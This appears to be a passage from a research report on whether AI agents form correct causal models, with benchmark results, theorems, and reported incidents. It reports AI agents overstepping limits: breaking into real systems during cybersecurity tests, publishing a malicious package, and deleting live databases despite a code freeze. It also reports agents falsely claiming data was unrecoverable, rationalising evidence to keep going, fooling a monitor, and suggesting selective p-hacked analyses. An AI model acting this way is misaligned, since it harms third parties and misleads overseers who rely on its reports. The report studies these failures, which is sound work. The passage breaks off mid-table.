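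Liu and colleagues' results also count against a general impossibility. Sonnet 4.6 nearly always found the right causes when it had controlled evidence, and GPT-6 Astra gathered such evidence itself. The theorem doesn't cover Liu and colleagues' agents, because they worked with numbers and could run real experiments in the simulator. Roy and Parbhoo argue more plausibly that it helps to take some decisions away from the model, as the purchase cap did. Intervening isn't enough by itself, since it didn't help Sonnet 4.6 in Deb and colleagues' test.

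*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that agents should prepare data, explain methods and run algorithms, but never supply arrows or causal conclusions. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score weakens the accuracy argument for this rule, but the paper's main argument is that once a model has contributed an arrow, nobody can easily tell whether it came from the data or from something the model had read. Giving variables random names removes this problem in a benchmark, but real variables have meaningful names.

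### Enough evidence but the wrong equations

Agents can also gather enough evidence and still build the wrong model. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave nine language models 80 simulated systems, such as two populations that compete for food. The agents bought experiments and wrote equations, and a separate program estimated the coefficients. Ji and colleagues then tested the equations under conditions the agents had never seen. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.

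For each of the 490 failures, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data the agent had obtained. The fitted model passed the tests in 55% of cases. In another 37%, it passed only when the fitting started from the true coefficients. The data were inadequate in only 9%.

The tasks demand different things, which would explain why this looks like the opposite of Liu and colleagues' finding. In Causal Discovery Bench, every relationship is linear and every variable is visible, so good experiments are nearly enough to determine the answer. In Ji and colleagues' systems, the agent must also work out which hidden variables exist and the shape of each relationship.

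In one case, an agent using a DeepSeek model revised its equations for two competing populations. The revision cut the error on the agent's own data by 76%, but raised the error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126. Passing required an error below 0.1. The new equations implied that one population would grow without limit once it passed a certain size, and the agent's experiments at the relevant settings had never reached that size. The agent could have discovered the problem by starting a run with a larger population before it accepted the revision.

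Agents also fail to use evidence they already have. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed or reversed the evidence for an answer. The agents often noticed the change but kept the original answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs of three older models. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and made claims they never tested in 53%. A language model labelled the runs, so these figures are approximate.

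Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the software around a model made little difference to its success. They tested two general ways of letting a model reason and call tools. Neither told the agent which comparison to make, whereas a written procedure for controlled experiments does. The finding therefore does not necessarily conflict with the gains from written procedures.

### Agents that run tests on real users

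Companies already use agents for this kind of work. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that proposes changes to product recommendations, reads the results of live tests and chooses the next version. The system increased the value of goods in shoppers' carts by 4.8%. It stores what it learns for later tests, so a false conclusion could influence many decisions.

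*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent at Meta that helps staff analyse experiments but leaves launch decisions to them. In a number of sessions, the agent suggested ways to make a disappointing result look significant, such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some users had requested this, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect.

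Even if the original experiment was sound, choosing the days by their results introduces selection bias. If a change has no effect and an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. People have always been able to keep making comparisons, but an agent can make each extra one in seconds.

At Meta, ordinary code calculates every number in the agent's reports. This prevents invented figures, but someone could still select only the favourable numbers, so Daley and colleagues also audit finished sessions for this kind of selection. They let the agent look anywhere when tracking down a fault, but say that a decision to launch should depend only on the measures, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment.

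## Agents that succeed without a correct causal model

In Causal Discovery Bench, even models that tested almost nothing sometimes named exactly the right causes. An agent is less likely to keep succeeding this way if conditions keep changing. If it keeps choosing well however its environment changes, it seems it must know what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

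### What the theorem says

In their setting, an agent sees some of the variables in an environment and makes one decision, which a known utility function scores. The environment can change through local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to a variable's value regardless of the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy in those conditions.

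Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph of all the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly, along with their probabilities. If its regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate model, which may be missing arrows for weak effects. When δ is small, the errors in this model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

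Low regret over this range of conditions requires causal knowledge. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment by making decisions at random. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. According to the theorem, a medical AI system that adapted equally well would need the same knowledge.

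### Reading the model off the agent's choices

A small example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, shows how an observer can extract the model. (The machine in this version is an addition. The original also describes the reward as "D AND Y", but its arithmetic fits a reward for guessing correctly.)

An agent guesses whether a machine will fail today and earns one point if it is right. The machine fails 70% of the time when its cooling fan is off and 10% of the time when the fan is on. An observer doesn't know these figures and can only ask the agent what it would guess in various conditions.

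1. The observer says that the fan is off, and the agent guesses that the machine will fail.
2. The observer then describes a mixture. With probability q, the fan is off and nothing else changes. Otherwise, an engineer makes sure that the machine runs.
3. The observer lowers q from 1 until the agent changes its guess. The machine fails with probability 0.7q, so an agent with no regret switches when 0.7q = 0.5, which is at q = 5/7.
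4. The observer sees only the switch, but can work backwards. The unknown failure rate multiplied by 5/7 must equal 0.5, so the rate is 0.7.
5. The observer repeats the questions with the fan on. The agent now starts by guessing that the machine will run, so the other half of the mixture is a machine that is certain to fail. The switch comes at q = 5/9, which implies a 90% chance of running and a 10% chance of failure.

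The two failure rates differ, so the fan affects failure. The observer can then use the same method to find what affects the fan, and so on up the graph.

The method still works if the agent is slightly imperfect. If its regret is at most 0.1 and it never randomises, it can guess wrongly only when the expected scores of the two guesses differ by 0.1 or less. With the fan off, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, so the observer's estimate of the failure rate is between 64% and 78%. With the fan on, the estimate is between 0% and 18%. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that the fan matters. If the fan reduced the failure rate only from 70% to 65%, the ranges would overlap and the observer could miss the effect.

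### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a narrower range of changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit several causal models, as the clinic's records do without the patients' ages, no training method can identify the right one from those data alone. An agent trained only on those data therefore can't be sure of low regret in all the other conditions.

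The theorem has exceptions even when its assumptions hold. A variable that changes an outcome's spread but not its average may have no effect on the best decision, in which case its influence cannot be inferred from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt show that such exceptions have measure zero. As with faithfulness, this is reassuring only if nothing has tuned the environment to produce them.

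The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes two further criticisms. The first is that real agents have to work out from their senses what has changed, whereas the theorem's agent is told. Richens and Everitt answer that coping with unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge. The second criticism is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent contains or consults such a model. This second criticism seems right, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the agent will choose well.

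The most important restriction for the cases in this report is that the agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. A guess about a machine meets this condition, but a central bank's interest rate and a thermostat's heating don't. Richens and Everitt imposed the restriction to simplify their proofs and expected that others could remove it.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions change the environment, and apply it to tasks with several agents and to sequences of decisions. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, illustrates the setting with a controller that decides when to run a garden sprinkler. The controller's utility is higher when the lawn is damp and lower when the controller wastes water. The lawn's dampness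 also depends on rain, which depends on the month.

The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier paper would leave out the part of this model that describes how variables respond when the decision directly affects them. It takes as given only which variables those are. In the garden, it could recover how the month affects the rain, but not how the sprinkler affects the lawn. An agent's beliefs about the direct effects of its own actions are often the ones that cause harm if they are wrong. The algorithm also requires an agent that always chooses optimally. Ceriscioli lists the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as future work.

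### Two models behind the same behaviour

An observer usually sees an agent act in only a few conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine what that behaviour reveals about the agent's choices in other conditions. They assume that the agent picks the action its causal model predicts will have the best result, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in its training conditions.

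Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make identical predictions about the original data but different predictions about these new patients.

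| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, true model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, false model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the false model would perform perfectly on the original patients but choose the worse treatment for everyone on the second drug. No one could detect the error by collecting more data from the original patients.

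The data limit treatment 1's overall advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points. This range includes zero, so an observer can't rule out either choice. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1 and half of them do well on treatment 0, so they contribute 20 points to treatment 1's advantage. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to better blood pressure, so they could add or subtract up to 60 points.

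The range would be narrower if more of the original patients had good blood pressure, or if the observer had also seen the system perform well in other conditions. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the system's past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

This is compatible with the earlier theorem by two of the same researchers. An observer who sees an agent make good choices under every intervention can recover the whole causal model, but seeing good choices under a single set of conditions can only narrow down the possible models.

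### Accurate predictions from a poor graph

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, measured both kinds of success in language-model agents. Each test simulates a laboratory with two crystals that obey the same hidden equations. The agent receives earlier measurements of resonance frequency and of properties such as temperature and radiation. It can experiment on one crystal by shifting a property (a soft intervention). It must then predict the other crystal's frequency from that crystal's visible properties, and submit a causal graph and an equation for the frequency.

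Yang and colleagues scored the graphs by F1, the combination of precision and recall that Deb and colleagues also used. The results are for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, on systems with six variables.

| | Correct predictions | F1 of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

At an F1 of 0.47, an agent that submitted the right number of arrows would get more than half of them wrong. Interventions greatly improved the graph. Predictions became somewhat less accurate, but the 12-point drop could be due to chance, since each setting had at most 50 systems.

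An agent can predict accurately with a poor causal graph because the prediction task needs only one of the equations. The agent can see all the crystal's other properties, so it only has to know how the frequency depends on them, not how they affect one another. Suppose radiation raises the temperature and temperature raises the frequency. An agent that knows only the second link can predict every frequency correctly. If its job were to raise the frequency by changing the radiation, it would think this was impossible.

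Other results from CausaLab fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues added a hidden disturbance to properties other than the frequency, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable systems stayed near its usual 48%, but its F1 fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. When the disturbance could affect the frequency, accuracy dropped to between 26% and 40%.

In another test, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. They conclude that the model used the results mainly as extra observations for fitting the frequency equation.

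An agent can also find a good causal graph and still predict poorly. When the equations were quadratic instead of linear, GPT-5-mini's accuracy halved to 24%, although its graphs were about as good as before. It often identified plausible causes but got the size or shape of their effects wrong.

Agents usually stopped experimenting early. On systems with four and five variables, they left about half of their intervention budget unspent, in successful and failed runs alike. Failed runs differed in that the agent's final theory usually contradicted data it had already collected. This would explain why agents did better when they had to check their theories against those data before answering. But the gain, from 48% to 60%, was only six more correct answers on 50 systems, so its size is uncertain. The check also can't detect a false graph that fits all the data, which is the problem in Bellot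 and colleagues' medical example.

These tests cover small artificial systems and models that are no longer the most capable. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in its Causal Discovery Bench panel suggests that newer models may do better, but the model only had to identify the direct causes of one variable, not a whole graph.

### Survivors with broken antennas

Most of the data in CausaLab are trustworthy, but *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents data that point towards the wrong action. The agent designs drones by dividing protection among seven components, including the engine, the wings and the antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and it sees the condition of the components only on drones that return. It then submits one design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones.

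In the antenna scenarios, the agent can't see the bad weather that damages antennas. A working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Most of the drones that return therefore have broken antennas, and an agent may conclude that it should protect the antenna better.

Deciding to strengthen the antenna by looking only at surviving drones is a form of selection bias, and a hypothetical example shows why it backfires. Suppose 90% of drones with a broken antenna survive and 50% of those with a working one do, ignoring any other effect of the weather. If a weak antenna breaks on 60% of flights, 74% of drones survive, and about 73% of the survivors have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna so that it breaks on only 10% of flights reduces survival to 54%.

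Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios, some with the antenna trap and some with a hidden confounder that links altitude to drone losses. The best possible designs have survival rates of 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0%, compared with 49.0% for submitting the initial design unchanged and 52.0% for random designs. The better agents therefore learned something useful, but not enough to find the best design reliably.

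Each agent also wrote a report explaining its design, and language models graded the reports. The graders gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. This may understate what the agents knew, because a short report can leave out part of their reasoning. The graders also agreed only moderately about causal reasoning.

The agents' designs are evidence that doesn't depend on the graders. In 74% of 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried at most two protection levels for at least one component. In about 10%, it found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with an antenna protection of 5, the highest level that is still optimal, and then submitted a design with 10. An agent that understood why the weak antenna worked would have had a reason to keep it.

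Chen and colleagues describe survival and understanding as "decoupled", which fits the altitude scenarios better than the antenna scenarios. Only two altitude sessions reached the top level of survival, and neither received any credit for causal reasoning. In the antenna scenarios, "decoupled" is too strong, because the average score for identifying the mechanism rose from 0.05 among the worst designs to 0.42 among the best.

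Understanding the mechanism also seems to help an agent choose a design that keeps working. Among designs with 75% to 85% survival in the small trial batches, those from agents that had identified the mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse. An agent that relies on trial results alone will sometimes pick a design that was just lucky, and that design's survival rate will tend to fall in a larger test. The comparison isn't an experiment, so more capable models might simply be better at both explaining and choosing designs.

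Removing the selection bias raised survival by 8.7 points for agents that gathered data over several rounds, and by 7.2 points for models that received all the data at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias hurt the first group more because biased data led to biased designs, which produced more biased data. This explanation is plausible, but a difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence for it.

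Some agents succeeded without learning anything about drones. An early version of the game accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and the agent repeated this name in its final report in 20% to 62% of runs, depending on the model. In those runs, access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. Someone who looked only at survival rates would have mistaken this increase for better causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

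### Whether reward strengthens a wrong model

A lucky success may do lasting damage if the agent learns from it. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that mistook two repelling magnets for attracting ones in a multiple-choice physics question but still chose the right option. Training that rewards only the final answer would reward this mistake.

An agent with a false causal graph sometimes gets the right result. If its reward depends only on results, training then makes it more likely to rely on the false graph again. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) call this entrenchment, and expect it to last until conditions change and the false graph stops working.

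Suppose a model uses a false shortcut in 60% of its attempts and correct causal reasoning in 10%, and both always give the right answer during training. The other 30% of attempts always fail. If developers retrain the model on its successes, it will use the shortcut 86% of the time and correct reasoning 14% of the time. Reward has increased both by the same factor, so the shortcut is still six times as common as correct reasoning.

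If conditions then change so that the shortcut works only 10% of the time, the model uses correct reasoning in about 63% of its attempts after one more round of retraining. Entrenchment can therefore be reversed if training continues in the new conditions and the model still sometimes reasons correctly. It is more dangerous when training has ended, or when the agent's own behaviour prevents conditions from changing, as happened with Sargent's government and its inflation target.

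Suppose a hidden common cause links X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Chang and Geng also prove that a learner whose reward depends only on X and Y then has no reason to reject an arrow from X to Y. This holds if the hidden cause influences the learner's choice of X, as it did for the gamblers in the casino. But if the learner sets X at random, its rewards will show that X makes no difference. The method that Chang and Geng recommend succeeds in the proof because it can intervene on X, so the proof is better evidence for experimenting than for any particular kind of reward.

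In their main experiments, they gave six language models 1,360 short written scenarios in which a correlation suggests an unjustified causal claim. They then challenged the models on their wrong answers, without further training. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its mistakes when asked whether it was sure, and 77.6% when the challenge named the error, such as selection bias. The correct answer was always "no", so any challenge that persuaded a model to change its mind produced the right answer. The results show that specific criticism is more persuasive than a general challenge, but they don't test entrenchment, because the models' stubbornness needn't have come from rewards for lucky successes.

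Research on mathematics comes closer to a test. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small Qwen3 model in two ways and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in a math competition.

| | Problems with at least one right answer | Problems with at least one right answer from sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
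| Reward for the reasoning as well | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The second method also led to 71% fewer "miracle steps", in which the model jumps to the right result without deriving it. Mang and colleagues think memory explains many of these jumps. When the model had to answer such problems without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time.

So the way developers reward a model can affect whether it reasons soundly. But this comparison doesn't show whether rewarding answers made unsound reasoning more common or merely failed to remove it. A mathematical derivation is also much easier to check than a causal model of the world. It is reasonable to predict that reward entrenches false causal models, but the prediction still needs a direct test. Researchers could train an agent in conditions where the same actions are best under both a false causal graph and the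 true one, and measure after each round of training how often the agent's choices in other conditions follow the false graph.

### Choosing the conditions for a test

The theorem implies that an agent with a seriously wrong causal model will do badly under at least one intervention. The experiments fit this, because the agents' high scores came from conditions that didn't expose their mistakes. Success is therefore evidence for a causal model only over the range of conditions in which the agent has succeeded. For example, an agent that guesses every day that the machine with the cooling fan will run has no regret while the fan is on, even if it doesn't know that the fan matters. If the fan is switched off, the agent will be right 30% of the time when it could be right 70%.

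A tester can't try every condition. Six yes-or-no variables, each of which the tester can leave alone or fix at either value, allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, not counting mixtures. The agent's intended use gives some guidance on which to test. If the agent has only made predictions so far, the tester should include the interventions it will make once it starts to act. In CausaLab, this would mean asking the agent to reach a target frequency by changing one property, as well as asking it to predict a frequency.

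Some tests need no intervention. In the medical example, the hospital could ask the system which treatment it would choose for a patient on the second drug. A system with the true model would choose treatment 1, and one with the false model would choose treatment 0. The hospital would still need results from patients on the second drug to learn which answer was right.

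## Incidents in which AI agents were wrong about what their actions would do

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September.

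Most of these models acted as if their actions had no causal effect on anyone outside the exercise. They got this assumption from the prompt and their training, not from experiment, and they largely kept to it even as their actions produced evidence against it.

### What the four models did

- **Claude Mythos 5** decided early on, around action 67 of 1,881, to publish a malicious package in a public software repository. It succeeded about 1,300 actions later. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model got into one security company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.
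- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to find the text on its intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. This happened in four separate runs, all against the same company, though the other runs were less aggressive.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
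- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

### Evidence that the models explained away

Mythos 5 noted early on that one website's use of defences against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded with fair confidence that it was in a simulation. It took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged, perhaps because its training data came from earlier years. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

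Anthropic later showed new copies of Mythos 5 each result of the model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies attributed 79% of the results to real systems. During the run, the model had clearly attributed only 1% to real systems. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. Realistic results are also weak evidence against a simulation, since designers try to make these exercises realistic, as Anthropic pointed out in July. The change over time is harder to justify. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers saying they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to its plan, fell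 to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package. The prompt hadn't changed and signs of a real internet had accumulated, so the model's stated belief moved in the wrong direction.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, much like the agents in Causal Discovery Bench that drew conclusions before experimenting. The internal research model did run tests, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It had found security certificates that matched the genuine ones, but also replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had put the figure at 31%.

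A perfect replica of the internet would return the same results as the real one, so no result of this kind could have refuted the model's theory. Instead, the model would have needed to estimate how likely it was that anyone had built such a replica for an exercise.

### Telling a false belief from recklessness

The AI models may have acted on a wrong causal model, or they may have known the likely effects but given too little weight to the harm. The people running the tests had also given them false information. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed that information and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

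The misconfiguration was certainly necessary, because a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. But it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. All nine therefore had the same false information. Mythos 5 was the least likely to hold back, and Claude Opus 5, a newer model, held back every time. (Newer models weren't always more careful. In the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.)

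Anthropic edited the transcripts and checked whether the models' behaviour changed, to tell whether they had acted on a false belief or from a lack of concern. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should stop it.

| | What made little or no difference | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet |
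| Internal research model | The name of a real company, which led it to stop in 5.5% of replays | A sentence in its own reasoning asserting that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | An instruction that access was prohibited |

With the stronger signs, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Even after the plain statement, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

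Some of the model's estimates also suggest that false belief doesn't fully explain its behavior. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if harming a real target would be less than about 20 times as bad as failing the exercise, which is hard to believe of an attack on strangers. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. It also replied that its next step, registering an account, was not the harmful one, which was a reasonable but incomplete answer. Across all the replays in which it acknowledged some chance of harm and was then asked this question, it stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

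Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real, and said so 89% of the time when asked, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, mainly because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. A notice that access was not permitted cut its activity against the company from 69% of replays to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. But it almost never checked whether it had permission, which Anthropic considers reckless.

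The internal research model is the hardest to classify. Researchers asked it whether it would continue if it were certain the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. In another replay, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Pressure to finish seems to have helped produce the false belief. If so, the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and a wrong causal model and too little concern for harm are not really separate explanations.

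In September, Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness. It withdrew its earlier claim that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which had relied on what the models said they believed. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide anything. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it never expressed, but these tools can produce false readings.

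This is a company's analysis of its own product, and language models graded most of the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for a separate investigation.

### Where the beliefs came from

Anthropic could not trace the behavior to one cause in training, but it offers a plausible partial explanation. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its surroundings are real will usually be right if it guesses they aren't. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, and it was right about the simulation each time. Stationarity, the assumption that the environment stays the same, failed when the model moved to the real internet, where the same actions had victims.

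Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic has built training environments with impossible tasks, where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these environments out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now regards this as a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with a wider set of such environments. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

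Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of a run lasting a thousand actions may therefore have little influence by the end.

Anthropic tested one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because after reading the reasoning, it also wrongly concluded that nothing was real.

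### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from database queries and then ran destructive commands, which wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had not realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database.

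It is unclear what the agent inferred from the empty results. It may have thought that the database had no data left to lose, which would be a wrong causal model. It may also have taken the database for a test copy, in which case the set-up misled it as it had misled SaaStr. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This doesn't show what it expected the commands to do. The freeze applied whatever the agent expected, so a false belief about the database would not explain why it ignored the order.

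The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory guide stated that a rollback also reverses database changes.

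This second mistake is easier to explain, because SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. That explains why the agent didn't know the answer, but not why it was certain. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin wasn't sure whether the agent had made up its answer or was unaware of the options. Replit attributed the mistake to "hallucination", but that term describes confident false statements without explaining what caused this one. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

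Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and giving the agent its documentation. Separating them is probably the more reliable fix, since it protects live data even when the agent is wrong about what a command will do.

### Repairs that made the fault worse

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and the recent backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

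According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. If so, this was an off-target intervention, meaning that it changed something besides what the agent intended to change. But the agent gave this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question from PocketOS's Jer Crane, and a language model could produce the same confession whatever had led to the deletion. The Verge also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

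Both of the other explanations have some support. PocketOS had not realised that the access token the agent found would allow such a deletion, so the operators also misunderstood the system. Deleting a whole volume is a drastic response to a login problem, even in a test environment, which suggests that the agent had too little concern about harm. We can't tell from the outcome alone how much each factor contributed.

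Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions before it published anything, so it had many chances to change its mind. The agent at PocketOS got its first clear evidence that it was wrong from the deletion, too late to prevent the damage. It could have prevented the damage only by checking what the volume contained, or asking, before the deletion.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage that lasted about 13 hours after engineers reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro had reportedly chosen to delete and recreate part of the live system. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) relies on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources for this account. Amazon blamed human error in setting permissions, not a malfunction of the AI, according to the technology writer PG (2026). Loose permissions explain why Kiro was able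 to delete part of the system, but not why it judged deletion to be a good repair. Without a record of Kiro's diagnosis, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether it misdiagnosed the fault or understood the fault and accepted the disruption.

Agents may soon do far more of the work of operating software. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to make agents the first to respond when software fails, with human engineers as a backup. It compares this to automating a control system, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. An agent in this role would face the thermostat's problem, because a working safeguard can look in the logs as if it does nothing. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) reports from experience with such work at Anthropic that Claude is very good at searching logs but still has trouble telling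 causes from correlations when looking for the root cause of a fault.

Companies could make future incidents easier to explain by having agents record what they expect a destructive action to affect before they take it. Investigators could then replay an incident with the mistaken expectation corrected. If an agent that deleted a volume leaves it alone once it knows the volume holds live data, the deletion probably came from a false belief. If it still deletes the volume, correcting its causal model won't be enough to prevent similar incidents.

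## Random trials that keep an agent's causal beliefs open to correction

An agent whose own behaviour confirms a false belief needs data about actions it does not favour. The most direct way to get that data is to permanently let a random draw decide a small share of the agent's decisions, and to record how likely each action was at the time. The agent that put every patient in the clinic on treatment 1 would then keep seeing a few patients on treatment 0.

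The recorded probabilities matter when the agent treats different cases differently. Suppose a hospital's agent usually gives a drug in severe cases and not in mild ones, but does the opposite 10% of the time. The expected results for 100 patients of each kind are as follows.

| Patients | Action | Probability of the action | Number of patients | Recoveries | Recoveries ÷ probability |
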